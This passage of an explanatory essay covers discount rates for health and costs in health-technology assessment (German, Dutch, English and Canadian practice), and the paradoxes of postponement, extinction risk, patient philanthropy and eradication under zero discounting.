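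With costs discounted at 3%, that range implies a health rate between 1.5% and 2.7%, and the vaccine would cost between about 15,600 and 22,200 per discounted QALY. Throughout the range, the current German rule makes the vaccine look less cost-effective than it should. The Dutch gap of 1.5 points is at the top of the range. England's gap in 1996 was 4.5 points, three times as large, so if English conditions were similar to Germany's, the old rule favoured prevention far too strongly. Jönsson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 1 to 3.5 points, which overlaps with the German range only between 1 and 1.5.

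The elasticity is the weakest part of the calculation. John and colleagues reviewed 16 meta-analyses of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. The elasticity estimates ranged from −0.26 to 2.27, and only three of the 16 meta-analyses reported any above 1. Part of the spread comes from selective publication. When one team corrected for it, an average elasticity of 0.90 fell to about 0.25 to 0.65. These lower figures make the upper end of the range for g_v look too high.

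The lower end may be too high as well. John and colleagues set it at 0.2 because smaller elasticities are relatively rare. But they also found ten studies of willingness to pay for a QALY, the unit that agencies use. Seven of those include estimates below 0.2, and in three of them every estimate is below 0.2. The only German study among the ten found elasticities of 0.12 to 0.40, which would put g_v between about 0.2% and 0.6%. A gap that small is still a reason for differential rates, though it would hardly change most decisions.

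John and colleagues acknowledge other problems. They chose the model's form because it is easy to work with, and it ignores uncertainty about future growth. Their figure for health growth leaves out improvements in quality of life, and including these would lower g_v. Most of the studies come from other countries and ask people about their own health, while a public insurer might care more about what people would pay for the health of others. The elasticities also come largely from comparing people or countries with different incomes, and a society that grows richer over fifty years may not behave the same way.

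On this evidence, g_v is probably positive but small. An agency that accepts this can either lower its discount rate for health or scale up future health gains, with the same result. John and colleagues point out that lowering the rate has become the usual method, even though it can make a claim about the relative value of health look like one about impatience. Scaling up future gains would keep the two claims separate.

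### Who bears the cost?

Even a reliable figure for g_v would not be enough to determine the right rates for every agency, because they also depend on the agency's aim and budget. In advice to Canada's assessment agency, Paulden and colleagues set out the conditions from the 2011 joint paper by Claxton and colleagues. In the table, r is society's discount rate for consumption, b is the real interest rate on government borrowing, and g_k is the growth rate of the cost-effectiveness threshold.

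| Aim and budget | Rate for costs | Rate for health | The rates differ if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare, open budget | r | r − g_v | the value of health changes |
| Welfare, fixed budget | r − g_v + g_k | r − g_v | the threshold changes |
| Health, fixed budget | b | b − g_k | the threshold changes |

With an open budget, extra spending on health comes out of taxes or contributions, so people give up other consumption. Money and health are then different goods, and g_v is the gap between their discount rates. With a fixed budget, a new treatment displaces other health care, so its cost is a loss of health to other patients. If the threshold is constant, a given sum displaces the same amount of health every year, and the analyst should discount costs at the same rate as health. If the threshold rises, the same sum displaces less health later, and she should discount future costs at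 a higher rate than health.

If r is 3% and g_v is 1%, the appropriate rates under an open budget are 3% for costs and 2% for health. Under a fixed budget with a constant threshold, both rates should be 2%, because the rising value of health lowers the cost rate as well as the health rate. An agency with such a fixed budget would be right to use equal rates but could be wrong to set them at 3%. The vaccine costs 18,100 per discounted QALY under either budget.

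Germany is close to the first row. Its statutory insurance covers almost 90% of residents and has no fixed budget, so contributions have to rise to pay for whatever patients are entitled to. John and colleagues chose Germany for that reason, and on these terms it is hard to defend Germany's use of the same discount rate for health and costs. NICE advises a health service whose budget Parliament sets, so the growth of the threshold matters more for England. An official threshold that is fixed in cash falls in real terms whenever prices rise. If the official threshold tracked what the NHS really gives up, that fall would be a reason to discount health at a higher rate than costs.

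NICE updated its manual on 31 March 2026 to include a change to its threshold. A single change is weak evidence of how the threshold will grow over the next thirty years, and a new official figure does not by itself alter how much health the NHS loses when it moves money from one treatment to another. There was even less evidence for Canada. Its agency was using 5% for both costs and health when Paulden and colleagues advised it. They judged that rate too high whether the aim was welfare or health, but found no estimate of how fast the threshold was growing in any province or territory.

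## Does refusing to discount future lives mean postponing help forever?

Longtermism is the view that people should be particularly concerned with how the long-term future goes. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley base this view on two claims: the future could contain a vast number of people, and the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. They assume ten billion people in every century and a 0.1% chance that humanity survives another billion years, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. They would save two people from torture in a hundred years rather than one person from torture in ten years.

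Refusing to discount future lives seems to encourage donors to postpone help. If help counts just as much later, and money grows in the meantime, a donor who could help now has a reason to wait, and she will have the same reason next year.

### Well-being, health and money

Longtermists reject pure time preference, but they can still discount money. Greaves and colleagues prefer a pound now to a pound in ten years, because people will probably be richer by then. In the Ramsey equation, setting δ to zero leaves a discount rate of ηg, which is 2% a year if consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1.

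Nor does it commit them to a zero rate for health. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that the health rate depends on how years of life contribute to well-being, and on whether society gives priority to people who are worse off. None of these cases includes any pure time preference:

- If years of life simply add to well-being, and society maximises the sum of well-being, the health rate is zero.
- If well-being is length of life multiplied by the utility of consumption, an extra year is worth more to a richer person. A society that maximises the sum should then value future years above present ones, which means a negative health rate.
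- If society also weights each person's gains in inverse proportion to her well-being, the health rate equals the growth rate of longevity. That was about 0.7% a year over the past century, and Fleurbaey and Zuber expect it to slow.

They favour a low positive discount rate on these grounds. Greaves doubts that the extra weight for the worse off is justified, or that it would produce a positive rate even if it were. A longtermist can therefore arrive at a zero discount rate for health, but longtermism alone does not imply one.

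Postponing help looks attractive when money is discounted at a positive rate but health is not discounted. If neither were discounted, delay would have no advantage.

### A programme with no best date

As Fleurbaey and Zuber accept, their reply to the paradox works only when the health rate is positive.

Take Gravelle and Smith's programme again, with a cost of 100, health worth 140 today and a cost rate of 6%. A health rate of zero means that the money value of health also rises by 6% a year, so the benefit has a present value of 140 whatever the start date. The net value of starting in year t is

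140 − 100/1.06^t

The programme's net present value is 40 if it starts now, 84 if it starts in year 10, 135 in year 50 and 139.7 in year 100. It approaches 140 but never reaches it, so starting later is always better. Even a programme whose benefit is worth only 10 today becomes worthwhile if it starts at least 40 years from now. A small positive discount rate for health changes this result. At 0.7%, the original programme has a best start date, about 35 years away.

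Fleurbaey and Zuber see nothing paradoxical in the zero-rate result, and they deny that it would lead to endless delay in practice. As a government puts off more and more programmes, the present population gets sicker relative to future populations, and its claim to help becomes more urgent. That raises the discount rate for health until further postponement is no longer worthwhile.

Their reply fits a government that postpones most of its health care. It is much weaker for a single programme, because postponing one screening round barely changes how needy the present population is. It also requires that society give priority to the worse off, or value life-years more when people have fewer of them. If years of life simply add to well-being and society maximises the sum, the discount rate on health stays at zero however sick people become.

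### The risk of extinction

Even someone who gives future well-being full weight should allow for the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy it. Greaves reports that the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, discounted well-being by 0.1% a year, which was Stern's estimate of the yearly probability of human extinction. He did not think that later well-being mattered less.

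Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is a constant p, and that extinction before the start date cancels both the cost and the benefit of the programme. The expected net value is then (1 − p)^t times the figure above.

| Start | No risk | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Year 27 | 119.3 | 116.1 | 90.9 |
| Year 64 | 137.6 | 129.1 | 72.3 |
| Year 100 | 139.7 | 126.4 | 51.1 |

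If each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of losing the programme, the best time to run it is about year 64, or about year 27 if the risk is 1%. By year 64 the discounted cost has fallen to 2.4, so waiting another year would save only about 0.14. This roughly equals the expected loss from a 0.1% chance of losing a programme worth nearly 138.

Even a very small annual risk is therefore enough to end the postponement, but only after a long wait. At a risk of 0.1% a year, starting immediately is best only if the programme is worth at least about 58 times its cost, and at 1% a year, about 6.6 times. An extinction risk of 1% a year is very high, since it would give humanity only a 37% chance of surviving a century. But an analyst can also include other ways a health programme could fail, which are probably much more likely than extinction.

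With an invested fund, the same risk does not remove the reason to wait. Suppose a health authority can invest 100 at 6% and always buy health at today's price, so that 100 buys 70 units. By year 50 the fund could buy 1,289 units. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the expected number is still about 780, and it keeps growing by almost 5% a year. By year 500 humanity would have less than a 1% chance of still existing, yet waiting longer would still raise the expected number. Waiting would lower it only if the yearly risk were above about 5.7%. The gains from waiting run out for the programme because it can never be worth more than 140, but the fund has no such limit as long as the price of health stays the same.

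### Giving now or giving later

Economists had described endless postponement before Keeler and Cretin wrote about it. In 1967 Tjalling Koopmans described the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", which Shiell (2005) explains in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*. A planner wants to maximise total well-being over an infinite future, without discounting it, and counts every person equally while the population grows at a constant rate. She can save now so that people can consume more later. Waiting always allows a larger population to share in the splurge, so it never comes, and no plan is best. Shiell's solution is to rule out any plan in which consumption later falls. This rules out the splurge, so the planner no longer has a reason to keep saving for one.

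Koopmans's paradox shares only its structure with the health version, because it has no separate discount rates for health and money. Greaves cites Keeler and Cretin for the health version, while Fleurbaey and Zuber discuss infinite postponement without citing them. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, came to the problem separately and called it the philanthropist's paradox.

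A donor who doesn't discount well-being invests her money because it will do more good later. She tells her trustees to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible. Waiting longer would always do more good, so they never spend the money and the trust does no good. But the fund may eventually be large enough to solve every problem it could address, and then the trustees would have no reason to keep waiting. The universe will also end, so they should spend the money while there are still people to help.

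The paradox is worse for a donor who values only people alive at the time of her decision. If her money doubles every fifty years, it could do sixteen times as much good in two hundred years, but by then everyone she now cares about will be dead. She might plan to spend it in fifty years on people who are alive today. At that point, however, she will also care about everyone born since, and will have the same reason to wait another fifty years. She can see in advance that these sensible choices will lead to an outcome she now considers worthless. She could legally commit to spending the money on a fixed date, but she would later regret it.

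The economist Philip Trammell argues that patient donors should wait, often for a long time, because interest rates partly reflect other people's impatience. Suppose investments return 7% a year and investors discount their own future well-being by 2% a year. They will be indifferent between spending now and next year if the cost of producing a unit of well-being rises by about 5% a year. A donor who values future well-being as much as present well-being can then do about 2% more good by waiting a year, 2.6 times as much by waiting fifty years and 6.6 times as much by waiting a hundred.

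Helping the poorest may be getting more expensive faster than that. But he argues that this can't last, because a donor could always give the money to ordinary investors instead, and the cost of helping them rises by only 5%. On these figures, the donor should invest forever. He avoids this conclusion by arguing that the opportunity will disappear at some point. A government may seize the money, people may become so rich that good investments run out, or the world may end. If nothing else intervenes before the world ends, the best plan is to give everything away on the final day.

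In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) models several funders who care about the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient funder spends nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funders' money already covers the early years, so the patient funder does more good by saving for the years after it runs out. The smaller his share of the original money, the more he gains by acting on his own patience instead of matching the others. He does eventually start spending in this model, but a funder who wants to raise human consumption in general could wait on the order of a thousand years. Trammell acknowledges that such a fund would probably not survive that long.

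In *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, whether waiting does more good depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. The paper compares a 5.2% real return on shares over 125 years with 2.62% yearly growth in the income threshold for the world's poorest tenth. If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being, waiting always does more good while that gap lasts. Even a 1% yearly chance of losing the money leaves an effective return of 4.2%. But the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes assumes that the value of extra income falls faster. Under that assumption, the model has a best date for giving, because there is a limit to how much good money can do for any group of people, and the limit falls as they get richer.

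Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that poor people could do the investing themselves. If a donor gives them 10 billion dollars now and they invest it at 7%, they and their heirs will have 8.68 trillion in a hundred years, as much as the donor would have had. If they would rather spend the money on food or medicine, that probably helps them more. Trammell answered on 29 December 2025 that people are impatient and don't care enough about their descendants, so a donor who wants the best for all of them should be more patient than they are. The dispute is partly about whether a donor may override recipients' choices, which estimates of investment returns can't settle.

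Bouchard's other argument is easier to test. At 5,500 dollars per life, 10 billion dollars saves about 1.8 million lives today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there in a hundred years may cost 7.5 million dollars, and the fund's 8.68 trillion dollars would save about 1.2 million. On those figures, the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the fund grows. Slower growth in poor countries would reverse the result. Trammell replied that his argument doesn't require a hundred years to be the right wait, only that some later date is probably better than now. A donor still has to find that date and protect the fund from mismanagement, changes of purpose and new laws until then.

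### When waiting loses the benefit

Work to prevent extinction is different because nobody can do it after the catastrophe. Greaves and colleagues give the example of an asteroid deflection system that costs 20 billion dollars and halves the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With an expected 100 trillion future people, the system would save 50 million lives in expectation, at 400 dollars each.

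Suppose the risk is spread evenly over the century, and a government waits fifty years before building a system that protects people until the century ends. The delay gives up half the protection, or 25 million expected lives. Discounting costs at 3% a year also reduces the present value of the cost to 4.6 billion dollars, so the cost per life saved still falls, to about 180 dollars. But the government has saved 15.4 billion dollars by giving up those 25 million lives, or about 620 dollars for each, and anyone who values a life at more than that should build the system now.

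Longtermists may still have reasons to save. Greaves and colleagues suggest a fund that pays out when a good chance to influence the long-term future arises, for example shortly before advanced AI comes into wide use. Both the fund and people's knowledge of what works would grow in the meantime. But spending on research and recruiting supporters is also an investment, and may bring higher returns than shares. Whether to save or spend now depends on which opportunities will disappear and which will improve.

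### Eradication and excessive sacrifice

Not discounting health can also seem to require too much spending now. In the eradication paradox, as Fleurbaey and Zuber describe it, a health service could eventually eliminate a disease that would otherwise keep shortening lives forever. If it doesn't discount the life-years saved, they add up to infinity, and even a small chance of success outweighs treating any finite number of patients today. The whole budget should then go to eradication. Christopher Murray and Arnab Acharya, in work on the Global Burden of Disease study, called this the only strong argument for discounting health.

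Greaves points out that the eradication paradox is an objection only to a zero discount rate for health, so it does not support discounting health and money at the same rate. Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that the choice is rarely all or nothing, because moving one dollar from eradication to treatment usually only delays eradication slightly. The service should therefore compare the patients it could treat now with those who would fill ill during the extra delay, and both numbers are finite. For a yes-or-no decision, they add that humanity will not last forever, so the number of people eradication would help is also finite.

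Even if the future is finite, the expected benefit of eradicating a disease can be very large. If a disease takes a million life-years a year and eradication would take fifty years, success would save about 950 million expected life-years, assuming a 0.1% yearly extinction risk. Discounting at 3% instead gives about 7.6 million. Comparing options at the margin does more to protect today's patients than accounting for extinction risk does.

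The economist Kenneth Arrow made a more general charge of excessive sacrifice. Greaves reports his claim that, because capital is productive, a generation with no pure time preference might have to save two thirds of its income for descendants who will be richer anyway. A simple model shows where such a figure can come from. If growth comes only from saving, consumption grows at g = s × r, where s is the share of income that people save and r is the return. Combining this with the Ramsey equation gives

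s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

If δ, the discount rate on future welfare, is zero, people should save a share 1/η of their income, where η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. That share is two thirds if η is 1.5 and one third if η is 3. If η is 1, people should save everything and never consume. Discounting for a 0.1% annual risk of extinction changes this very little, since with a 5% return they should still save 98%.

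Fleurbaey and Zuber answer that hardship makes the present generation's consumption more valuable, which raises the discount rates until saving should stop. In the model, this holds only if η is high enough. When η is 1, consumption becomes more valuable as people get poorer, but not fast enough to outweigh the return on saving. The reply therefore depends on giving strong priority to people who are worse off, and a longtermist who rejects that priority may have to accept very large sacrifices.

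Arrow thought a generation could recognise a duty to treat all generations equally without sacrificing itself completely to it. Some people would express this by adding pure time preference to the discount rate. Greaves replies that favouring one's own family is reasonable in private life, but a public body plausibly owes future people as much as present ones. She allows one counterargument, that today's contributors may have a special claim on a budget they paid for. Even so, discounting health would be a poor way to honour that claim, because most prevention benefits people who are already alive, and a discount rate would give their health in forty years less weight than their health today.
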